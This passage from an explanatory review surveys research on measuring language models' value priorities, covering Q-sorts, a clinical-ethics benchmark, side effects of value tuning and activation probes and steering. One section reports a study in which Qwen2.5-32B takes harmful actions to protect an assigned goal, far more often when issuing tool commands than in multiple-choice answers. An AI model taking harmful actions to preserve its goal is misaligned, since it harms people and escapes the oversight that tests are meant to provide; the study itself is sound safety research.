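This score is hard to interpret because it compares two different kinds of variation. The human arrangement comes from the three viewpoints, while the model's comes from the main ways its own ten sorts differ. A model that produced the Empathic Protection sort perfectly ten times would get no score, because its sorts would not differ. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B got no score because they gave the same sort every time. Among the models scored at temperature 0, the three with the least consistent sorts (GPT-5.1, GPT-3.5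 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3) had the highest scores. So the ranking may partly reflect how much each model's sorts vary.

A simpler comparison avoids this problem. The researchers averaged each model's ten sorts and correlated the result with the human viewpoint closest to it. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities do look quite different from those of all three groups.

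The sorts also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average sort correlated with the original one at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, based on three runs per prompt. Ranking 140 statements at once may be too difficult for some models to do reliably. If so, a low match with people partly reflects failure at the task rather than different values.

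Q-sorts are designed to identify distinct viewpoints within a group, and 35 people are enough for that. Leaving out any one participant hardly changed the three idealized sorts, with average correlations between 0.95 and nearly 1. But we can't tell from this check which viewpoints another 35 people would have produced, and Liberty & Accountability is based on only five people. The researchers also chose participants for variety, so we can't infer how common each viewpoint is in general, even though 22 of the 35 held the first one. A model that matches none of the three viewpoints might match a fourth that this sample missed.

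### Clinical cases that set principles against each other

A widely used framework in medical ethics names four principles without ranking them: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a benchmark built from 50 clinical cases, each with two defensible recommendations that favor different principles. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the decision depended on medical evidence rather than values.

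Each recommendation has a tag for each principle, which records whether it promotes the principle (+1), violates it (−1) or leaves it unaffected (0). Subtracting the second recommendation's tags from the first's gives the value-difference vector. In one case, a physician must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. The tags for the hold are (−1, +1, +1, −1), in the order autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence, justice. If discharging the patient promotes autonomy and affects no other principle, its tags are (+1, 0, 0, 0) and the value-difference vector is (−2, +1, +1, −1). Every vector in the benchmark has at least one positive and one negative number, so neither recommendation in a case is better on every principle.

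The researchers fitted four weights to each respondent's choices with the logistic rule:

log-odds of the first recommendation = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J.

With weights of 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the score for the hold is −0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1, so this respondent would choose it 48 percent of the time. If the weight on beneficence were 1.0, the figure would be 57 percent.

Twelve models answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician, and 25 US physicians answered each case once. The researchers converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100. The table shows these percentages for some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which they tested later. The last column gives the distance from the physicians' combined profile, where 0 means identical. Only 5 percent of the comparison distances for individual physicians were above 0.147.

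| Respondent | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians combined | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 0.016 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 | 0.093 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0 | 68.7 | 13.3 | 5.9 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 0.176 |

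Chandak and colleagues emphasize that eight of the original 12 models fall within the physicians' range. The exceptions are GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. However, each physician's profile comes from only 50 answers, and the resulting noise widens the range. When the researchers used a statistical model to account for this noise, four more of the AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, probably fell outside the range.

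All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than it has in the physicians' combined profile. Seventeen of the 25 physicians gave it more weight than any model did, and six of the models gave it less weight than any physician did.

The conversion to percentages exaggerates differences between the fitted weights, so the percentages should not be read as exchange rates. GPT-5.2's percentage for beneficence is 11 times its percentage for autonomy, but the weights calculated back from those percentages differ by only 0.63. If one recommendation were one step better on beneficence and the other one step better on autonomy, the formula would predict that GPT-5.2 chooses the first only 65 percent of the time.

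GPT-5.2 gave nearly the same answer every time on 80 percent of cases. The four weights therefore describe a tendency across cases, and other details must determine most individual decisions. One likely reason is that the tags don't record how strongly a recommendation affects a value. A recommendation that slightly inconveniences a patient and one that overrides a dying wish could both count as −1 for autonomy.

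The tags are also open to dispute. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, any two of them agreed on only 59 percent of tags on average, mostly because they disagreed about whether a recommendation affected a principle at all. With the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and two kept the same order of all four. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. So the finding that GPT-5.2 is far from the physicians is more secure than the finding that it puts beneficence first.

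The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation got more than 70 percent of their votes. The models were no less consistent on these cases than on others, and the pattern was similar for divided Reddit dilemmas. Their explanations usually mentioned principles on both sides, but patients consulting the same model would nearly always get the same recommendation. The researchers worry that a widely used model would apply its own priorities to all its patients, who could otherwise have found a physician with different ones. An update can also change those priorities, since GPT-5.6 Sol's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six cases.

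### What else moves when a model changes one value

A developer who tries to reduce the weight a model gives to power may change its other values too. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) propose a way to measure such side effects. Their dataset contains 29,568 combinations of a social scenario, a value and an action that either expresses or suppresses that value. A model rates each action on a five-point scale, and the researchers convert the rating to a score between −1 and +1 for the value. They repeat the test after trying to change one target value, then calculate how much the score for each value changed in each item.

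The gain is the average movement of the target value. The "tax" measures how closely the ten Schwartz values move together, based on the correlations between their movements. If security moves most in the same situations as power, for example, both contribute to the tax, whether the changes are good or bad. A uniform drop in support for tradition would add nothing to the tax, because it would not vary with any other value. A separate measure, the average movement of each value divided by the size of the target's gain, would show the drop.

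The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B. In most experiments they tried to change the model by putting two, four or eight examples in its prompt, and they trained only Qwen3-4B. Across the prompting experiments, gains ranged from −0.18, where the prompt backfired, to 0.83, while the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values that changed most along with others. These three are adjacent on Schwartz's circle, which the researchers see as a sign that the side effects follow the structure of human values.

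The training experiment shows why gain alone can mislead. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to give power less support and tested it at several points during training. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the gain fell from 0.120 at one point to 0.109 at the end, while the tax rose from 0.126 to 0.158. Stopping at the earlier point would have given a slightly larger gain with less movement in other values. Training on example answers produced a best gain of only 0.029 and a final gain of −0.008. The paper's text says that training on example answers achieved the higher gain, but its figures for individual training stages show the opposite.

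These taxes are small. If the published formula included each value's correlation with itself, the tax could never be below 1, so the researchers must have left those correlations out. On that reading, a tax of 0.09 to 0.15 means that changes in two values typically correlate at only 0.03 to 0.05. The tax was about the same for GPT-4o-mini, whose support for hedonism rose by only 0.02 to 0.06, as for Gemini, whose support rose by 0.65 to 0.83. Much of the tax may therefore be random variation between two rounds of answers. Testing an unchanged model twice would show how much tax that variation produces on its own.

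### An assigned goal against a harm

Some safety tests give a model a goal that it can preserve only by doing something harmful. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked whether the pull of the goal and the pull against the harm combine in a regular way. They studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It first compared 14 goals with one another by importance and 18 harms with one another by severity, and the researchers placed each list on a scale. They then paired goals with harms to form 252 conflicts and tested the rule

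log-odds of the harmful choice = α + β·(importance of the goal) − γ·(severity of the harm).

The effects of the goal and the harm largely add up. The rule explained 56 percent of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting, and did almost as well when an entire goal or harm was new. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised the figure only to 59 percent. The researchers built the scales without comparing goals with harms, so the rule's fit is good evidence of a real trade-off, with the same form as a·h − b·k in the honesty example. The fit rose to 81 percent when the researchers estimated a separate effect for each goal and each harm from the conflicts. A goal's importance among other goals therefore doesn't fully determine how much it counts against a harm.

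The answer format affected how often the model favored the harmful option. The researchers rewrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios and varied only how the model had to respond. When it had to pick a label, it favored the harmful option 38 percent of the time. When it had to describe its next action in a sentence, 52 percent of the answers that settled the conflict were harmful, and when it had to issue a command to a software tool, 85 percent were. A multiple-choice test would have made this model look much more cautious than it was when asked to act. These figures may not apply to other models.

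Adding the fictional scenario, by contrast, lowered the log-odds of the harmful choice by a roughly constant amount and partly preserved the order of the conflicts. Such a shift changes the threshold at which the model chooses the harmful option but leaves the relative weights of goal and harm much the same. Testing with a short prompt that omits the scenario can therefore roughly show which conflicts are riskiest, but the resulting estimate of how often the model chooses harm could be badly wrong.

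### What verdict accuracy would miss

Accuracy compares a model's verdicts with reference answers one case at a time. When physicians split almost evenly on a case, either recommendation agrees with many of them, so the models' low weight on autonomy shows up only across many cases. A Q-sort can reveal priorities even where everyone agrees on the verdicts. If a model correctly labeled all 140 statements as sound moral principles, its accuracy would not show which ones it would give up first.

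Comparing a model's questionnaire answers with its choices in conflicts can reveal that it endorses a value but seldom favors it when it conflicts with another, even if each answer is acceptable. Measuring all ten values before and after training can catch side effects that a test of the target value would miss. The goal and harm scales predict choices in new combinations, so they can show that a model is following a general rule, which a high score on familiar cases can't show.

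These measurements are more useful if they predict behavior outside the test. *LitmusValues* (Chiu et al., 2026) inferred models' value priorities from their choices in dilemmas. These priorities predicted risky behavior both in those dilemmas and in HarmBench, a separate safety benchmark. The forum post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* reports weaker results for ordinary questions. Its rankings, based on 43,960 questions that each involve two values, predicted models' behavior only some of the time. Even an accurate ranking would not predict every choice, because a model may favor a lower-ranked value when much more of it is at stake.

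## Reading value trade-offs from a model's internal activations

Researchers who use questionnaires, forced choices and Q-sorts infer a model's priorities from its answers. With an open-weight model, they can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They have found directions in these activations that correspond to values, and one recent method uses such directions to predict which of two conflicting values a model will favor. This work gives good evidence that models represent which values are at stake, but much weaker evidence about how much of one value they give up for another.

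### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called its activations. OLMo-2 1B, a small model, uses 2,048 numbers per token, and larger models use several thousand. Each list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict something about a text, such as whether it describes a betrayal. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a text whose activations lie further along it gets a higher score for betrayal. Researchers can also find a direction by averaging the activations for texts about betrayal and subtracting the average for other texts.

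A probe shows only that the activations contain some information. To test whether changing the activations changes the output, researchers use steering, which usually means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. They can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it.

### Two things called geometry

Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Many papers call the pattern of these angles the geometry of a model's values. This differs from policy geometry, the trade-off structure, which describes how choices change as the stakes change.

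The angles between the directions that represent values in a model do not determine how the model trades those values off. Suppose two models both store an act's honesty gain h along one direction and its harm k along another, at right angles. A probe could read both amounts perfectly in either model. A later layer computes 2h − k in the first model and 0.5h − k in the second. For an act with h = 3 and k = 3, the first model computes 3 and accepts the act, while the second computes −1.5 and rejects it, because the first gives honesty four times as much weight relative to harm.

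### Constitutional Value Potentials

Some AI companies write constitutions that state which principles their models should follow and which take priority when they conflict. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) asked whether different value conflicts share a common structure inside a model. They wrote 379 requests covering ten values and sixteen pairs of those values. In one request, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. In the main experiments, Che and Wu instructed the model to put one of the two values first.

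Five models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Phi-4) answered each request many times. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each answer preserved each value, and the difference between the scores determined which value had won. Che and Wu then took three steps:

1. For each pair of values, they fitted a probe that predicts this difference from the activations, which gave one direction per pair.
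2. They found the single axis that these directions have most in common.
3. They gave each value a number, called its loading, so that the difference between two loadings matches how far that pair's direction points along the axis.

The prediction for a conflict between values i and j is

m = (λᵢ − λⱼ)·z,

where λᵢ and λⱼ are the loadings and z is the position of the model's activations on the shared axis. A positive m predicts that value i wins. Suppose harmlessness has a loading 0.6 above that of helpfulness, and honesty has one 0.4 above it. Harmlessness is then 0.2 above honesty, so the method can make predictions about conflicts between those two without any labels from such conflicts.

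Che and Wu measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that the method assigns a higher risk of violation to a randomly chosen answer that broke the stated priority than to a randomly chosen answer that followed it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For pairs whose labels the method had no access to, the average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the model. Che and Wu calculated AUROC separately for each instruction, so detecting which value the instruction favored could not raise the score.

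These scores come from activations averaged over the whole answer, so the method may partly be detecting what the model has already written. AUROC also barely tests the size of the loadings, because only the sign of λᵢ − λⱼ affects it. This difference is constant within one pair and layer, so changing it from 0.2 to 2 multiplies every score by ten without changing their order. In Qwen2.5-14B, the loadings of honesty and privacy differed by only 0.007, yet AUROC for that pair was 0.93. The loadings therefore cannot serve as value weights, and Che and Wu leave calibrating them to future work.

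For three pairs, they also tested a version that fits the strength of the shared axis using the pair's own labels. This version can predict from the prompt alone. The table compares it with a text classifier trained on the same labels and with a baseline whose only input is which value the instruction favored. Each range covers the three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| What the method reads | Shared axis | Text classifier | Instruction only |
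|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, before any answer | 0.79–0.88 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Full answer | 0.87–0.92 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Prompt with no stated priority | 0.73–0.79 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.50 |

The scores in this table pool both instructions, so they can't be compared with the earlier scores of 0.69 to 0.81. The text classifier is a weak comparison because it only counts words and word pairs, and before the answer it does no better than the baseline. A second language model reading the prompt would be a harder test. The last row is the most impressive, because the axis still predicts the outcome when there is no instruction to detect.

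The method works best when one of the values is helpfulness or autonomy, and less well on pairs of protective values, such as fairness and privacy. When Che and Wu resampled the requests, the loadings for fairness and privacy had the right order only 39 to 67 percent of the time in four of the five models. The shared axis seems to represent a broad contrast between protecting people and doing what the user asks. Removing a direction for refusal left most of the predictive signal, so the axis does more than detect refusals. But a model could have such an axis without consistently ranking privacy above or below fairness.

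The steering test by Che and Wu fixed the position of Qwen2.5-7B's activations along the composed direction, first at one end and then at the other. On all eight pairs, the value that the direction favored did better. The difference between the two values' scores, which can range from −100 to 100, moved by 42.8 points on average. Directions fitted to each pair's own labels moved it by 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2. Seven of the eight pairs involved helpfulness or autonomy, and the effect on the eighth, honesty against wellbeing, was small. The test is therefore good evidence that the broad contrast affects behavior, but it hardly covers conflicts between protective values.

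### How moral concepts are arranged

Other studies look at the directions for values themselves. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers used short scenarios to find a direction for each of five moral foundations, then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation lay further along its direction. Before post-training, the posts did so in all 35 combinations of foundation and model, so models can acquire these distinctions from predicting text alone. Some separations were slight, since the researchers report only that AUROC was above 0.55 in every case.

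Post-training changed the directions, making care easier to distinguish in Llama-3.1-8B but all five foundations harder to distinguish in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along a foundation's direction shifted answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 cases, though the researchers had chosen each model's layer partly by how regular this response was. Since the questionnaire doesn't force a choice between values, an increase in care scores doesn't show how much loyalty the model would give up for care.

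In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral foundations on three OLMo models. In the smallest model, the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for probes of six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. So the foundations are distinct but share something, which might be morality or just emotional charge. He found no sign of the division moral psychologists draw between foundations that protect individuals and those that bind groups. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so his test could not have given a statistically significant result.

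Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations in conflict accounted for about 12 percent of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4 percent for unrelated foundations. The two usually contributed about equally, and he takes this as a sign that the model represents the conflict without having resolved it. But he trained these probes to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, not to predict which side the model would take, so a model that always put care above authority could produce the same result.

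Schwartz's circle of values predicts more specifically that neighboring values should have similar directions. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) compared this circle with the directions for 20 values. The rank correlation between the theory's predictions and the directions' cosine similarities reached 0.51 in Qwen3.5-9B before instruction tuning (a form of post-training), and at most 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. The fit is real but loose, and the published p-values exaggerate its certainty because they were calculated as if the 190 pairs of values were independent, although each value appears in 19 of them.

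The fit also depended on how the researchers obtained the directions. The closest fits came from differences between average activations or similar statistics. Methods that adjust a direction until the output changes gave correlations near zero. One of these, OPT, still raised the share of answers that favored the target value by 9.6 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B, close to the 11.7 points for the best method. The gap was wider in Llama-3.1-8B, at 6.0 points against 19.9. A direction can therefore steer a model towards a value without fitting the circle. However, directions that fit it better had more predictable side effects, tending to raise support for neighboring values and lower it for opposing ones.

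### Moral value mixed with other kinds

Reading a trade-off from activations is harder if a model confuses the quantities being traded. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) took 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and varied either the grammar of the sentence or the price of an object in the background. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.46. The model gave a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

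The effect on ratings of economic value was stronger in that model. These ratings correlated at 0.73 with how moral people found the action and at only 0.30 with the object's price. In larger and newer models, morality often did not affect grammar ratings but still affected ratings of economic value, with a correlation of 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano. Grammar and price had little effect on moral ratings, which remained accurate.

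In three open-weight models, Cho and colleagues intervened on the moral direction while the models rated grammar and prices. The correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. They had to reverse the direction's contribution because removing it did not reliably affect even moral ratings. They leave the effect on choices to future work, but it could matter for exchange rates. If a model values money less when the surrounding act is worse, an experimenter who varies only the harm also changes how much the money counts, and the fitted rate mixes the two effects.

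### What steering adds to correlations

A probe finds a correlation, so the activations along its direction may not affect the model's behavior. For example, *Representation Without Control* (2026) identified a direction that tracked whether a gambler had already cashed in a gain or loss. But across matched pairs of prompts, differences along that direction had a correlation of only 0.07 with differences in the bet.

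Steering can show that changing the activations changes the output. The direction that best reads a value is often not a good one for steering, although *BACH-V* (2026) assumes it is. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probe directions steered weakly, partly because they overlapped little with the difference between average activations. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the direction that best separated the outcomes of conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition.

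Successfully steering a model with a direction does not show that the model normally relies on it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered Gemma-3-27B's choices with a preference direction. Removing that direction changed only 1 to 2 percent of choices, fewer than removing a random direction did. The model may store the same information in several places, so that losing one copy makes little difference.

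The strength of steering also doesn't correspond to a level of stakes. In Bianco and Shiller's *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), Gemma-2-9B chose a number to earn points, and the highest-scoring option came with a stated amount of pain. Probes could read the intensity of the pain from the activations, although the researchers fitted and scored them on the same prompts. Steering along the direction from pain to pleasure shifted the model's preference between the options. But without steering, the model almost always avoided the painful option, so its choices gave little evidence of how much pain it would accept for a point.

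### Testing an axis at new stakes

The closest existing experiment varied the stakes directly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's diabetes risk was high or low. The prompt stated how much worse one kind of error was than the other, with eleven ratios from 20:1 to 1:20. Under the standard rule from decision theory, a patient counts as high-risk when the probability of disease exceeds

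p* = (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case).

The threshold is 33 percent if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and about 5 percent if it is 20 times as bad.

Probes could read the patient's risk about as well as standard classifiers predict it, and could read which error was costlier. But changes along the cost direction were associated with changes in the answers only in the two larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. A larger number in the prompt often shifted the answers the same way regardless of which error it applied to. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing responded in the right direction to both kinds of cost and kept the ratios in the right order. Liu and colleagues read the answers from the next-token probabilities, so models that reason first might do better. Still, probes can read both the risk and the relative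 costs in a model that does not combine them properly.

A similar experiment could test an axis for moral values. Researchers would write conflicts with stated amounts of honesty gained and harm caused, each from 1 to 5. They would use these cases to find the axis and to fit how the model's choices depend on where its activations fall along it. Without changing the axis or the fit, they would then predict the model's choices for amounts up to 20. The new cases should include acts that gain 5 units of honesty and cause 20 units of harm, for which a weighted rule and a threshold on honesty predict different choices. The axis would have to predict the new choices better than a logistic rule fitted to the same low-stakes choices, since otherwise the activations would add nothing to what the model's behavior already shows.

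Steering the model at several levels of stakes could then show what the axis controls. Suppose the model scores acts by h − 0.5k, so it is evenly split when the harm is twice the honesty gain. Steering along the axis might add 2 to every score or double the weight on honesty. The table shows the harm at which the model would be evenly split in each case.

| Honesty gain | No steering | Push adds 2 to every score | Push doubles the weight on honesty |
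|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 40 |

The two pushes have the same effect at a gain of 2, so only results at the higher stakes can show whether the push made the model more willing to accept harm in general or changed the exchange rate. Che and Wu's steering test can't separate these possibilities because its requests don't vary the stakes in steps. The test also sets the activations to a fixed position on the axis, which erases any information about the stakes stored there.

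Researchers could also check the axis by removing it. If the model relies on the axis to weigh honesty against harm, its choices should then respond less to changes in the stakes, and the drop should be larger than after removing random directions. Exchange rates also shift when a model chooses while writing a news article or a Reddit post, so researchers should repeat the predictions in a second setting without refitting the axis. If the axis predicts the points of even split in only one setting, it describes the model's trade-off only in that setting.
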